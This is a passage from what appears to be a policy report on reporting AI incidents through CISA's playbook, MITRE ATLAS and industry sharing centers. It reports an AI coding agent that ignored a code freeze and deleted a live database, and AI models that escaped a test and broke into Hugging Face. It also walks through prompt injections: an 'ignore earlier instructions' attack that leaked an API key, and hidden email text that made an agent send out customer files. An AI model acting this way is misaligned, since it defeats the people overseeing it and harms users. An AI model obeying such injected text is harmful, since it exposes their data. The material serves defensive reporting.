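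In the detection section, the company lists how the attacker got in, how the attack was discovered, and any indicators of compromise, with dates and times. A separate section covers weaknesses in systems and networks, including ones nobody has exploited yet. If the company has an unpublished demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, CISA wants the company to submit it through CISA's vulnerability reporting page rather than by ordinary email.

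The heading on affected AI components adds the most to what an ordinary security form asks for. CISA asks for the model's name, version, task, architecture, source and stage of development, and what the company knows about its training data. It also asks about the model's developer, any agents or outside platforms in use, and the underlying software. An investigator would want almost all of this for a malfunction too.

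The company then estimates how many users the incident directly affected, where they are and what information they lost. It also lists the outside systems that the model could reach, and rates the harm as negligible, minor, moderate or severe. CISA gives only financial and reputational harm as examples, so a company would have to add physical injury on its own initiative, even after an attack.

The heading on broader impact covers an intruder's movement from one system to another, stolen data, interrupted business and effects on suppliers. Under mitigations, the company reports what it has done, such as restoring an earlier version of a model. The attacker profile describes the attacker's identity, tools, techniques and attempts to hide evidence, if possible with references to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The technical data can include the hostile prompt and the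 model's answer showing that it worked.

A company can email all this to the JCDC or enter it in CISA's encrypted web form. JCDC partners who use the web form should also email a JCDC representative, presumably because submissions do not go straight to the people who work on AI.

### What CISA does with a report

CISA staff first combine the report with others on the same activity, check it, and remove indicators that they judge to be benign. If CISA passed on a victim's list of suspicious addresses without removing one that belonged to a large cloud provider, thousands of companies might block a service they depend on.

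CISA staff then analyse the information, remove details that would identify the sender, and add what they know from other sources, such as a link to an earlier campaign. For example, if a company reports a strange prompt, CISA can see whether three others reported the same prompt that week, which the company may not know.

In the last stage, CISA acts on the report. For some reports it may only circulate a warning, but others lead to what it calls enhanced coordination, in which several organisations often work on the problem at once. CISA bases its actions on a broad criterion, "the nature of the identified threat or vulnerability", and can change them as the situation develops. The form's entries are a better guide to what is likely to count. They cover exploitation already under way, the number of users affected, and effects on critical infrastructure or the federal government. The possible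 actions include notifying victims, sharing ways to detect the attack, publishing intelligence and disrupting the attacker's infrastructure.

### The MathGPT example

The playbook's worked example is an attack on MathGPT, a public website that answered maths questions. A user typed a question in ordinary English, and OpenAI's GPT-3 model turned it into a short program. The website ran the program and displayed the result. This design was sensible because GPT-3 did arithmetic badly on its own, but it let anyone who could influence the model's output choose what code the website ran.

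In January 2023 a user tried prompt injection on the MathGPT website, telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and write a different program. One program printed the website's stored settings, including its secret key for GPT-3. An attacker could have used the key to run GPT-3 at the operator's expense. Another program put the site into an endless loop, so it stopped responding. The user disclosed the problem, and the MathGPT team replaced the key and began filtering certain prompts.

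This event fits the form well, even though it involved no malware or hostile network address. The prompts are the evidence, and the form has a place for them. The operator can identify the weakness (code from the model ran where it could read the site's secrets) and describe the fix. CISA's staff might notice that the fix is incomplete, because a reworded prompt could get past the filter. They could advise operators to run code from a model in an isolated space that contains no secrets.

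The MathGPT incident was too small to justify enhanced coordination on its own. The useful result of reporting it would be an anonymous warning to everyone who runs code written by a model. If CISA had already received similar reports about, say, a bank's data analysis tool, this one could have helped reveal a much larger problem.

The other two cases involve more conventional weaknesses. Clearview AI sells a facial recognition service that searches photographs collected from the internet. In 2020 a security researcher found that anyone could register an account on the company's password-protected private code repository. The repository contained working credentials, copies of the company's apps and keys to cloud storage with about 70,000 video samples. Getting in did not require tricking a model, but an attacker with access to training data might have been able to make the system misidentify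 people.

PyTorch is a widely used toolkit for building AI models. In late December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package to a public software library with the same name as a component that PyTorch's test version needed. For about five days, people who installed that version on Linux could get the attacker's package instead of the real one, and it collected information from their machines. This is the easiest of the three cases for CISA to act on because other organisations can search for the package's name and file fingerprint in minutes, whereas a prompt like the ones used on MathGPT can be reworded in endless ways.

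### The same form without an attacker

Suppose a health company's chatbot tells a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin that a high dose of ibuprofen is safe. The combination can cause serious bleeding, and the patient ends up in hospital. After her doctor complains, the company finds the same advice in records of 30 other conversations and sees no sign that anyone tampered with the model or its sources. It bought the model from a developer that also supplies other health companies. The table compares the health company's report with one on MathGPT.

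| Heading | MathGPT | Medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A successful attack and a vulnerability | Dangerous advice, but no attack, scanning or suspicious activity |
| Detection | The user's disclosure, with his prompts | The doctor's complaint and the times of the conversations; no route of entry or indicators |
| System and network vulnerabilities | The site ran the model's code where it could read secrets | Empty |
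| Affected AI components | GPT-3 and the website that used it | Complete |
| Victims | The website's operator and users | Complete, once the company adds "physical injury" as a type of harm |
| Broader impact | Exposed key, possible costs, interrupted service | Possible danger to patients of other companies; nothing on an intruder's movements or stolen data |
| Mitigations | New key, filtered prompts | Chatbot no longer answers questions about medicines |
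| Attacker profile | A user who disclosed what he had done | Empty |
| Technical data | Hostile prompts and the output they produced | An innocent question and a wrong answer |

Two headings stay empty, and four others are only partly usable. CISA welcomes incomplete reports, so the blanks wouldn't stop it from accepting this one, but the disclaimer probably would. The person who first sorts the reports would see a risk to health with no malicious activity, and could properly tell the company to use its own procedures.

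Even if a sympathetic analyst kept the report, it would stall at validation. The only technical traces would be the company's own addresses and files, which the analyst would remove as benign, leaving nothing to compare with other intrusions. An analyst used to intrusions might also take the blank attacker profile to mean that the investigation had barely started, when the company had looked for an attacker and found none.

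Yet CISA could help a great deal by taking one of the actions on its list, which is to find out which other companies use the model and warn them, as it does after an intrusion. It would need the model's name and version, the question and the answer, all of which are on the form. But the report would fail before reaching this step, where it would be most useful.

The result would be different if the company found that someone had planted false information about ibuprofen in a document that the chatbot consulted. The patient's injury would be the same, but the company would have a route of entry, a vulnerability and an attacker to report, and CISA could search for the same document elsewhere. The company may not know on the first day which of these happened. If it has any real reason to suspect tampering, it should report the event as unconfirmed suspicious activity and correct the report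 later, but it shouldn't invent a suspicion to get the report accepted.

### Is the narrow scope justified?

There is a reasonable case for leaving safety incidents out of CISA reporting. CISA's job is to defend computer systems and infrastructure, and its staff are not qualified to judge an AI's advice about warfarin. Network defenders can act on a hostile address immediately, but most could do nothing with a transcript of a medical conversation. Other regulators deal with medicines, cars and discrimination, so companies might have to report the same event to two agencies, each of which might assume the other was handling it.

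The argument about authority is right about CISA's expertise but weaker about its powers. CISA cannot order a private company to withdraw a dangerous chatbot, but it usually cannot order one to fix a software flaw either. It mostly warns and coordinates, and it needs no special power to read a report that a company emails voluntarily. A better reason for caution is that the sender may lack legal protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers AI information only if it qualifies as a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure, which a record of bad medical advice almost certainly does not. If CISA invited safety reports through the same channel, some companies would wrongly assume that the law protected them.

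Part of the concern about usable data is the volume of reports. Chatbots make mistakes constantly, and a team that received every complaint would soon miss the intrusions. But CISA could limit reports to severe harm or to faults in models that many companies use, and its form already collects the information needed to apply such a limit. The form's questions about models are also the ones that best apply to malfunctions. The form lacks only a few, fairly simple questions: whether the company looked for an attacker, how often the fault recurs, who has been hurt, and which other products use the model.

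Duplication is a problem only if another agency is collecting the reports. If the chatbot counts as a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration is a natural place to report this incident, but a general-purpose chatbot that answers a medical question may not count. The disclaimer leaves the company to work this out alone. CISA could keep its scope and still list the agencies that take reports of injuries, or offer to forward misdirected reports. Either change would cost far less than running a second reporting system.

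The narrow scope is therefore right for deciding what CISA's analysts investigate, but it is a poor reason to turn callers away without telling them where else to report. Simply deleting the disclaimer would be a mistake, because CISA would then receive reports that it had neither the staff to assess nor a procedure to act on, and companies might think that sending them was enough.

### The playbook since January 2025

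CISA promised periodic updates, but almost two years later there is no public sign of a revised edition. Raunak and Cihon were still quoting the January 2025 text in May 2026. There is also no public account of CISA handling a real AI incident under the playbook. This is only weak evidence that nobody has used it, since CISA removes senders' names and many reports would carry labels that restrict sharing, but it means outsiders cannot check whether the procedure works, or how quickly.

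The JCDC has had much less capacity to run it. CISA published the playbook six days before President Trump's inauguration, and the new administration soon began cutting the agency. Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (June 2025) reported that work with industry had stalled. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, had also ended an advisory council through which companies and the government shared threat information.

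The next month, a contract with the technology firm ICF expired. One person familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive that the number of ICF contractors at the JCDC fell from more than 100 to 10. The JCDC had only a small federal staff and relied on contractors for everyday work, such as writing memos and arranging meetings. A reporting procedure depends heavily on this kind of work, because someone has to read the email, call the sender back and find the right person at another agency. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on operations but declined to identify them.

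By May 2026, CISA as a whole had lost about a third of its workforce, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). It had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and it was not among the agencies with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model. An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know who to share threat intelligence with, which is a serious problem for a procedure that depends on personal contact with the JCDC. Some experts also doubted how effective CISA had been before the cuts, so its 2024 staffing is not a perfect standard.

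CISA has since planned to hire more than 300 people for critical roles, although the administration's budget proposal would cut up to 766 full-time positions. Nobody outside the agency seems to know exactly what it can still do. In August, five members of the House Homeland Security Committee asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to study the cuts (Cybersecurity Dive, *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce cuts*, 2026) and assess what capabilities CISA had lost along with the staff (Government Executive, *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*, 2026).

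CISA has also been dealing with a different kind of AI incident, in which attackers use AI agents to automate parts of a break-in. Its 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), warns about tools that do this, such as Artex and Cairn. CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure companies. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA declined to say how many federal agencies were affected.

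Most of these attacks probably fall outside the playbook's idea of an AI cybersecurity incident. If criminals use Artex to break into a county's payroll server, the AI belongs to the attackers and the county has no affected model to describe, so an ordinary cyber incident report would do. This fits the alert's description of the tools as faster and able to hit more targets, but not as a source of new techniques. The alert's advice is mostly familiar, such as patching promptly and deciding in advance who may isolate a system. CISA lists six further resources, but not the playbook, and the alert doesn't tell victims where to report an attack.

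The FBI is also working on reporting. On 1 December its director, Kash Patel, promoted Countershift, an initiative partly meant to "streamline reporting" so that news of an intrusion reaches people who can respond immediately (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). This could help victims who don't know whom to call, but it could also give them one more place to choose from unless the FBI and CISA pass reports to each other quickly.

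CISA has gone beyond attackers in one respect, by helping to write the October 2026 guidance on control incidents, under which developers should notify the government. The playbook's form would suit some of these incidents well. Hugging Face could have completed most of it after the July break-in, leaving the attacker's identity blank until OpenAI supplied it. OpenAI would have found the form harder to complete, because it would have been describing its own models as the malicious actor. A report on an agent that made a payment without permission, but broke into nothing, would have almost as many blanks as one on the medical chatbot.

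The checklist is still a good guide to what a company should collect when reporting an attack on its AI system. Given the staff losses, the company would be wise to submit the report through CISA's web form and also email the JCDC, rather than rely on one contact who may have left. It should also ask for confirmation that a person has read the report, and start warning its customers and the model's developer without waiting for a reply.

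## Recording and sharing incidents through MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also collects incident reports. It launched this service in October 2024 for "attacks or accidents", but it designed both the catalogue and the report format around attackers, so accidents fit them badly.

### How the catalogue is organised

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, it began in 2020 under another name, and MITRE built it with Microsoft and other contributors. They modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, which most security teams already know. ATLAS has four main kinds of entry:

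- A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system.
- A technique is a way of achieving it, such as tricking someone into installing poisoned software. Some techniques have sub-techniques.
- A mitigation is a measure that can stop a technique from working.
- A case study breaks a real attack, or a realistic test, into the techniques used.

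Fourteen of ATLAS's 16 tactics come from ATT&CK, because an intruder moving through a network towards an AI system behaves much like any other. The two new ones are AI Model Access, which covers how much of the model the attacker can reach, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations aimed at the model. CyberDefenders illustrates them with a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's testers attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The testers queried the model often enough to build a working copy (access), then searched the copy for inputs it handled wrongly (staging). Those inputs got the real model to approve requests it should have refused. A network monitor might have shown only a lot of valid requests.

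Since September 2025, MITRE has also graded techniques by the evidence for them (*Updates*, 2025). A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a realistic test, and a "realized" one has been used in an actual attack. A small security team can start with the realized techniques.

The catalogue is growing quickly. The table compares the September 2025 release with the 7 August 2026 release, whose totals appear in Vectra AI's *AI agent security*. MITRE now publishes updates monthly, so the current figures are probably higher.

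| | September 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 46 | 77 |
| Mitigations | 26 | 37 |
| Case studies | 33 | 68 |

Much of the growth concerns AI agents. Vectra AI counts 29 techniques and sub-techniques specific to agents in the August release, along with seven mitigations. The release also divided "tool poisoning" into three sub-techniques. An agent uses tools, such as a program that sends email, and reads a written description of each one. An attacker can corrupt the description, the program itself or the results it returns, and each kind of corruption needs a different check. In one case study, an email tool called postmark-mcp worked properly for 15 versions, but the next version secretly copied every message to an attacker. A check of the tool's description would probably have missed the change.

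Security companies contribute many of these entries. Zenity, for instance, sells protection for agents and helped write several agent techniques. These commercial interests affect which problems get into the catalogue first, but they are no reason to distrust a technique backed by a documented attack.

A shared vocabulary also lets analysts compare attacks. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that in February 2026 MITRE mapped several incidents involving the open-source agent OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques. MITRE was looking for "chokepoints", the techniques that attackers rely on. A defender who blocks a chokepoint may stop several attacks at once.

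### A tax fraud as a sequence of techniques

One ATLAS case study describes how two people in China stole $77 million by defeating a facial recognition system that guarded the Shanghai tax authority's invoicing service. Liaghati and Baker (2024) divide the fraud into four steps. The table gives the closest ATLAS tactic for each.

| What the thieves did | Closest tactic | How it served the attack |
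|---|---|---|
| Customised a cheap phone to show a fake video feed | Resource Development | They could feed the system any video they liked |
| Bought photos of real people on the black market and turned them into crude videos of moving heads, eyes and mouths | AI Attack Staging | The videos imitated a live person |
| Registered accounts with the victims' details and showed the videos to the facial recognition system | AI Model Access, then Initial Access | The model accepted the videos, so the thieves got in |
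| Sent invoices from a shell company to supposed clients | Impact | They turned the access into money |

The thieves prepared the phone and the videos on their own equipment, where the tax authority could not have seen them. The authority's first chance to stop the fraud was at registration, for instance by asking the person on screen to do something unpredictable. After that, it could have limited how much a new account could invoice, which would have worked without any improvement to the model.

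A bank that verifies customers by video could use the same sequence to look for gaps in its own defences, even though the original attack targeted a tax system. This is the main advantage of describing attacks by technique. Knowing a hostile network address helps defenders only until the attacker changes it, but the trick with the phone will work against any system that accepts its camera feed as genuine.

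### The AI Incident Sharing initiative

ATLAS case studies are public, and few companies want to publish their own failures. The AI Incident Sharing initiative is meant to address this reluctance. Anyone can submit an incident on its website, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership in a trusted community that receives anonymised reports (MITRE, 2024). Offering membership in return for reports is sensible, because companies would otherwise have an incentive to read others' reports without submitting their own. Companies that have had no incidents can still take part, since Liaghati and Baker also invited submissions about successful tests.

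Sixteen organisations worked with MITRE on the wider project:

- the banks Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Standard Chartered;
- the technology and telecoms companies Fujitsu, Intel, Microsoft and Verizon Business;
- the security companies AttackIQ, BlueRock, Cato Networks, CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer;
- the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, the hospital group HCA Healthcare, the Cloud Security Alliance and FS-ISAC, the financial industry's ISAC.

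MITRE's announcement does not list OpenAI, Anthropic or Google among the project's partners. They may still receive reports as members of the trusted community, whose members the announcement does not name.

*Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) lists four kinds of information that MITRE wants: the AI components affected, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. Christina Liaghati, who leads ATLAS, told IT Brew that few of the fields are compulsory, to make reporting easier (*MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, 2024). CISA's checklists are much longer than MITRE's list of fields.

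MITRE receives the reports under a data sharing agreement and stores them in a protected database. It removes details that could identify the sender before sharing them. This is difficult for AI incidents. For example, if only one hospital group uses a certain model to read scans, naming the model in a report about scans identifies the group. But without the name, the model's other users cannot tell that the warning concerns them.

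The ShadowRay attacks show why a confidential channel could be worth the effort. Ray is software for running AI work across many machines, and one of its interfaces did not check who was sending it instructions. Security scans did not cover the problem because people disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability or an intended feature. Colter and colleagues report that attackers exploited it for seven months, stealing data and using victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency, at an estimated cost of almost $1 billion. A confidential report from an early victim could have warned others before that disagreement was settled.

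### Why the record uses STIX

MITRE based the record on STIX 2.1 (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard machine-readable format for threat data. Colter and colleagues explain that they wanted it to fit existing cybersecurity standards. Security teams already have software that reads STIX, so they don't need a new system for AI.

A STIX report is a "bundle" of objects joined by relationships. For the Shanghai fraud, one object would represent the thieves (a "threat actor"), another their fake-video trick (an "attack pattern") and a third the tax authority (an "identity"). One relationship would record that the thieves *used* the trick, and another that they *targeted* the authority. A bank's software could then find every bundle that contains the same trick, whereas if the reports were in ordinary prose, a person would have to read through them.

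MITRE publishes both ATLAS and ATT&CK in STIX, so a single report can link a stolen password, which ATT&CK covers, to the later attack on a model.

### What has come of the initiative

MITRE has not published how many incident reports it has received, and there is no public example of a shared report that prevented an attack. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies, but no total for incident reports. At launch, the system was still in beta testing, and the dashboard that Liaghati and Baker presented was "notional".

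The rising number of case studies is weak evidence that the initiative works. For example, Amazon Web Services and Koi Security had already published the facts behind two of them. MITRE credits one 2025 case study to a user submission, but companies could submit case studies to ATLAS before the confidential channel existed.

MITRE doesn't describe individual reports because they are confidential, but it also doesn't publish the total number, which would identify nobody. Public databases of AI harms publish theirs. Without a total from MITRE, a company can't judge whether membership is worth the work of submitting a report. Companies may soon have another option. In August, Muncaster (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that an industry group including NVIDIA had announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange.

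### Encoding an accident

The launch announcement uses the word "accidents," which suggests that the initiative has a broad scope. MITRE also runs ASIAS, a database the aviation industry uses to share safety information, and cites it as a model for the initiative. Aviation safety reports routinely cover mistakes and equipment failures.

Descriptions of the service since then have mostly focused on attackers. Liaghati told IT Brew that it would meet a need for data on how AI systems are being "attacked in the wild". Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes it as a site for reporting "malicious acts". In their slides, Liaghati and Baker label one example an exercise and another an incident, using "incident" to mean a "malicious attack by an adversary".

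The Replit incident, in which a coding agent ignored Jason Lemkin's code freeze and deleted his live database, is a good test of whether an ATLAS incident record can describe an accident.

| Part of the record | Entry for the Replit deletion | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| AI components | The coding agent and its model | Yes |
| System and users | The live database, Lemkin and the people listed in it | Yes |
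| Attacker | None | No |
| Detection | Lemkin's account and the agent's chat replies | Yes |
| Tactics leading up to the damage | None, because the agent already had access | No |
| Technique that did the damage | "Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation" | In name only |
| Mitigations | Human approval for the agent's actions, tighter permissions for its tools | Yes |

MITRE (2023) defines ATLAS as a collection of adversary tactics and techniques, so its data destruction technique describes an attack. Although the deletion had no attacker, it otherwise appears to fit the technique, since the agent destroyed data with a tool it was allowed to use. If analysts filed it under this technique, counts of attacks on agents would include one that never happened, but if they left the technique blank, a company searching for cases of agents deleting databases would not find the most useful one.

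The mitigations fit because they limit what an agent can do, regardless of who or what is to blame. Lemkin had only instructed the agent to get human approval, and a control that enforced this instruction would have blocked the command.

STIX is only part of the problem. A bundle doesn't have to contain a threat actor, and STIX 2.1 includes an object for incidents. However, that object has few fields beyond a name and a description, so an accident would be recorded as a paragraph of free text, which software can't easily compare with other cases. MITRE could add proper fields for accidents through an extension, which the standard allows.

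A control incident can be easier to encode than a simple accident. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, they behaved like intruders, so tactics such as Initial Access and Lateral Movement describe their actions well. The attacker field is again hard to fill in, because a control incident, as NIST, NSA and CISA define it, has no adversary to name. According to Vectra AI, the August release had no case study of the July intrusion. It came out only a few weeks after the intrusion, so MITRE may not have had time to add one.

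Leaving accidents out also distorts what people learn from the catalogue. Most of the agent incidents that Vectra AI reviewed were attacks, or weaknesses that researchers had found by attacking. An attacker needs a way in, so a review of attacks will find faulty permissions and tools. Vectra AI's conclusion that none of the incidents "traces back to a model being wrong" is therefore weak evidence of how often models fail on their own.

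The events of summer 2026 suggest that companies can make use of reports about each other's accidents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that after OpenAI's test became public, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. They had no hostile address to search for, but they knew where to look because they knew what had happened at OpenAI.

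A better argument for leaving the catalogue alone is that ATLAS is useful because it describes what attackers do, and adding hundreds of software faults would make it harder to use for that purpose. MITRE could keep the catalogue as it is and change the separate incident record instead. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network called for a related change, an extension of ATLAS. Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that existing federal incident definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

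### The Software Engineering Institute's proposal

At NIST's May 2026 workshop, Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute proposed documentation that starts from the AI system. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) gives three reasons why AI failures are hard to document. They depend on where someone uses the system and with what data. They can begin at many points in the system's life, such as during retraining or even the response to an earlier incident. Their causes are also difficult to work out from observable behaviour.

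She suggests linking incident reports to the public registries of AI systems that some governments already keep. A registry entry typically lists the system's purpose, its inputs and outputs, the AI techniques it uses and the parties responsible for it. All of this information can be recorded for incidents without an attacker, though some of it would help more than the rest with accidents.

Naming the responsible parties would help most. After an accident, investigators could use this information to find who can fix the system and warn its other users, much as they use the attacker field in a security report to find whom to stop. For the Replit deletion, the entry would list Replit and the supplier of the underlying model, if that was a different company.

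A statement of purpose gives investigators something to compare the behaviour with. It would work well for a model with a narrow purpose, such as screening benefit applications, but less well for a coding agent, because "writes and edits software" covers both a sensible change to a database and a disastrous one. The deletion was wrong because it violated Lemkin's freeze, which no registry would contain.

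Inputs and outputs are useful if they show what the system can affect. An entry showing that a coding agent can write to live databases would have revealed the risk before the accident. The AI techniques field is the least useful here, since thousands of other agents also use a language model. The model's name and version would help far more.

The link to the system's history may be the most valuable part of the proposal, because it could replace the attack sequence. Investigators would record, in order, the decisions and changes that led to the accident. For Replit, they might record that the agent received access to the live database, Lemkin announced a freeze, no control enforced it, and the agent issued the command. Each step suggests a remedy, as does each step of the Shanghai fraud.

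Registry fields alone would not supply all of that, because a registry describes a system in general, not a particular incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that reports include activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, which would cover the missing details. With these added, the attacker field could become a question about the cause, with the options "attacker identified", "attack suspected", "investigated and no attacker found" and "not yet known". *Position* (2024) proposes a taxonomy for security incidents and treats information about the attacker as a possible later extension, so even a record designed for security incidents can omit it.

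Turri also proposes an anonymous channel and a mandatory repository under federal oversight. Anonymity matters more for accidents than for attacks, because an engineer who reports an accident may be admitting her own or a colleague's mistake. A mandatory repository would bring in more reports, but many of those reports would have the same gaps if it used MITRE's current fields.

An international standard may eventually settle which fields to use. NIST's *ISO/IEC 25870* describes a draft standard for the data elements in reports of AI system incidents. Its drafters have studied ATLAS, the CVE list of software vulnerabilities, and American reporting systems for faulty medical devices and unsafe consumer products. A person reporting an unsafe product identifies it and describes what went wrong or who got hurt, without having to name a culprit. If the standard keeps that approach, MITRE could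 add the standard's fields to the STIX record and make the ATLAS techniques an optional part for attacks.

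## Sharing incidents through industry information-sharing centers

A company can warn its peers about an AI incident through MITRE's scheme, but most large industries already have their own centers for this. A bank would normally go to the financial industry's ISAC, which can remove the bank's name and pass the warning to other members. The right center for an AI developer is less obvious, since its customers are in every industry. The Trump administration planned an ISAC for AI in July 2025, but almost a year and a half later there is no public sign that it has opened.

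### The planned AI-ISAC

Under the AI Action Plan, the AI-ISAC would promote the sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure, as Cybersecurity Dive quotes it. The plan assigned the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set it up, working with the National Cyber Director's office at the White House and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. This makes some sense because a hospital and a power company may use the same model. If someone attacked both through a flaw in that model, the health and electricity ISACs might each see only one case.

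"AI-security threat information" could mean information about attacks on AI systems, about attackers who use AI, or both. Whichever is meant, malfunctions are outside the remit.

In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo with several options for the plan was circulating among agencies and that he knew of no completion date. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he was looking for the right balance between government and industry leadership.

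The White House has since created other groups. In July it set one up for AI developers and providers of essential services, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Its members share information about software flaws that advanced AI systems have found, to avoid duplicating work. That overlaps with what an AI-ISAC might do, but it isn't clear that a developer whose own model was under attack would report it there. In October President Trump announced an AI task force that did not include CISA, Geller reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). The administration hasn't said it has dropped the AI-ISAC, but its attention seems to have moved elsewhere.

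The IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's information-sharing center, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government doesn't need a new center for AI threats. It argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has proposed separate ISACs for phishing or customized malware. An ISAC is supposed to look at all the threats its members face and tell them which matter most. The IT-ISAC already has forums for AI threats, other ISACs also monitor them, and the government could send all of these centers its intelligence now.

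This is a good argument about attackers who use AI. A hospital needs to know that a convincing email is fraudulent, and it matters little whether a model wrote it. The argument is weaker for attacks on the models themselves, where the important link between victims is often a shared model rather than a shared industry. The IT-ISAC also has an interest in the outcome, since a new center might compete with it for members and attention.

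Andersen's remarks are the closest thing to a public reply to the IT-ISAC. He said the government did not want to copy what private groups already do, which concedes part of the IT-ISAC's case. But he also wanted to avoid a poor design that would lead the industry to form "a separate, parallel group" later, though the leading AI developers already had their own group when he spoke.

### What AI developers share with each other

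Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on the safety of the most advanced models. Its member companies signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The slides on frontier AI risks from NIST's May 2026 workshop list three kinds of information that the Forum shares:

- vulnerabilities and weaknesses, meaning exploitable flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning;
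- threats of unauthorised access to a model or manipulation of it, including traces of attacks;
- "capabilities of concern", which could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced hacking or help with chemical and biological weapons.

An ordinary ISAC would share the first two kinds of information but probably not the third. If one developer finds that its unreleased model can plan an attack on a power grid, its competitors may be a few months from the same result. A warning would give them time to prepare tests and safeguards.

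The three categories still leave out a lot. A chatbot's dangerous medical advice isn't an exploitable flaw unless someone can use it on purpose, and it is neither a threat to the model nor a large-scale capability. An agent that breaks out of a test fits only partly. Its hacking skill is a capability of concern, but no category clearly covers the fact that it used the skill without being told to, which other developers would also want to know. The slides do not specify what members must share, how quickly, or who inside each company can see it.

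The Forum separates this sharing from formal incident reports to an authority and from incident response, which is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting.

If a member discovered that a jailbreak had defeated its biological safeguards, it would tighten its classifiers (response), describe the jailbreak to other members (sharing), and notify a government if the law required it (reporting). Each step can start without waiting for the others. The slides warn against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. They are right, because even a prompt report does not stop the jailbreak.

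They also advise against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger a duty to report. A company that fears triggering such a duty will tell its competitors less. But under this advice, six or seven developers could know about a serious failure without any regulator knowing.

### What the 2015 Information Sharing Act protects

A company that warns its competitors about an incident takes some legal risks. A supplier might sue it for revealing confidential details, a competition authority might question the contact between competitors, and a government agency might have to make public what the company sent it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of this risk for two kinds of information, cyber threat indicators and defensive measures.

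A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify a cybersecurity threat or a security vulnerability. The statute's examples include hostile scanning, a way of defeating a security control, and the harm an incident caused. A "defensive measure" is something that detects, prevents or reduces such a threat or vulnerability. One example, which WilmerHale cites from the official guidance, is a way of searching network traffic for suspicious patterns.

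Both definitions depend on what counts as a threat. Under the statute, a cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. The definition excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service.

The company may share qualifying information only for a cybersecurity purpose, and it must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. When it shares with the federal government, it generally has to use the DHS channel to be protected from lawsuits, so emailing an official at another agency may not be enough. CISA's *NonFederal Entity Sharing Guidance April 2024 Update* (2024) notes that the authority covers receiving information as well as sharing it.

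In return, nobody can sue the company for sharing the information, and the exchange does not break antitrust law. Information the company gives the government keeps its legal privileges and trade-secret protection, according to Carlton Fields, and is exempt from disclosure under freedom of information laws. Governments can't use it to regulate the company's lawful activities, though they can use it when writing new cybersecurity rules.

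The Act protects a company for sharing information about an incident, but not for the incident itself. If thieves steal a company's customer files, the customers can still sue over the theft, and a regulator can still demand the company's own records.

### An attack trace and a malfunction

In a hypothetical case, an insurer uses an AI agent to read claims sent by email. An attacker sends a claim with instructions hidden in white text on a white background, and the agent forwards several customers' files to an outside address. The insurer's security team finds the hidden text and the address, and writes a filter that removes invisible text from incoming mail.

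The Act covers all three. The hidden text shows a method of exploiting a vulnerability, the address identifies where the stolen files went, and the filter is a defensive measure. If the attacker put a real customer's name on the claim, the insurer should remove the name, since other insurers can look for the hidden text without it. The insurer can then send the rest to its ISAC, labelled green, and to CISA through the DHS channel.

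But protection does not cover everything the insurer might put in the same message. Suppose a manager adds that the agent could access every file because nobody had bothered to restrict it. Other insurers might find this very useful, but they would not need it to identify the threat, so a careful lawyer would probably delete it.
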